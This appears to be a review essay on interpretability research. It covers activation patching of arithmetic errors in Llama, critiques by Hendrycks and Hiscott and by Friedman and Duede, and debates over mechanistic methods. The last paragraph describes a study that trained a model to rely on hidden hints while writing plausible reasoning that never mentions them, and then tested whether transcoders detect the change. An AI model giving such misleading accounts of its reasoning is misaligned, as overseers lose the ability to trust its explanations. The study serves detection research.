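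Some of the better results in 2026 were diagnoses of models' errors. When Llama gave a wrong answer about months, Feucht and colleagues copied its internal total into an ordinary addition problem, and the total was correct in 63% of these tests. The model had usually added correctly and then failed to convert a number like 30 into a month. Researchers couldn't have told which step failed from the wrong answers alone.

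Naganna and colleagues studied arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format and got wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared units from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This suggests that the model doesn't have separate machinery for each format. It shows little about how the machinery works, because the successful run had already solved the same problem and the copied activations may have carried the answer. The method also isn't a practical way to fix errors, since it requires a run that got the right answer.

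### Critics who would start elsewhere

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the mechanistic approach is mistaken. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare language models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following molecules. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that anyone can reduce terabytes of weights to a short explanation. If that were possible, they suggest, a much simpler model might have worked from the start.

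The explanation of Haiku's addition fits in a paragraph, but it covers only a tiny part of what Haiku does. Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument is that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The arithmetic research supports this argument. Nikankin and colleagues investigated why Llama gets some sums wrong. They found that the wrong sums had more relevant rules on average than the right ones, but the rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer. This explains the errors after the fact but would be little help in predicting them. By contrast, McCoy and colleagues had predicted many of GPT-4's mistakes from its training task alone.

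Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record and find almost no useful results. They cite a technique for highlighting the important parts of an image, which gave nearly the same results after researchers randomized some of the network's layers, and a unit in a language model that seemed to have a clear meaning until someone tested it on a different set of sentences. Because of these failures, researchers now use untrained networks and unfamiliar data as controls. The review leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. Lindsey and colleagues argue that such a method should be judged, like a microscope, by what it lets people discover.

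Hendrycks and Hiscott instead prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many units and adjust those patterns to change a model's behaviour. This is fairly similar to what mechanistic researchers do with features. The two sides disagree mostly about whether to also trace the steps between one pattern and the next. Tracing them may be unnecessary for some purposes, such as making a model refuse more often, but it was necessary for the Dallas sentence, where the question was what steps the model took.

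In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider the methods some researchers use to search inside language models for states like beliefs, desires and intentions too fragile for that purpose. They want to begin with severe tests of behaviour in a wide range of realistic settings, and to use mechanistic tools as part of that work. Their objection has less force against the research on arithmetic, because researchers can study a feature for "ends in 5" without deciding whether it is a belief.

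The case for studying behaviour is strong even when a model's own account of its reasoning is false. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Google model to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without. Comparing these scores shows that it uses the hints, but only someone who already suspected this would think to remove them. Singhal and Kumar therefore also tested whether transcoders could detect the change without anyone knowing in advance what it was. They applied transcoders that other researchers had trained on the original model to the altered one and looked for anomalies.
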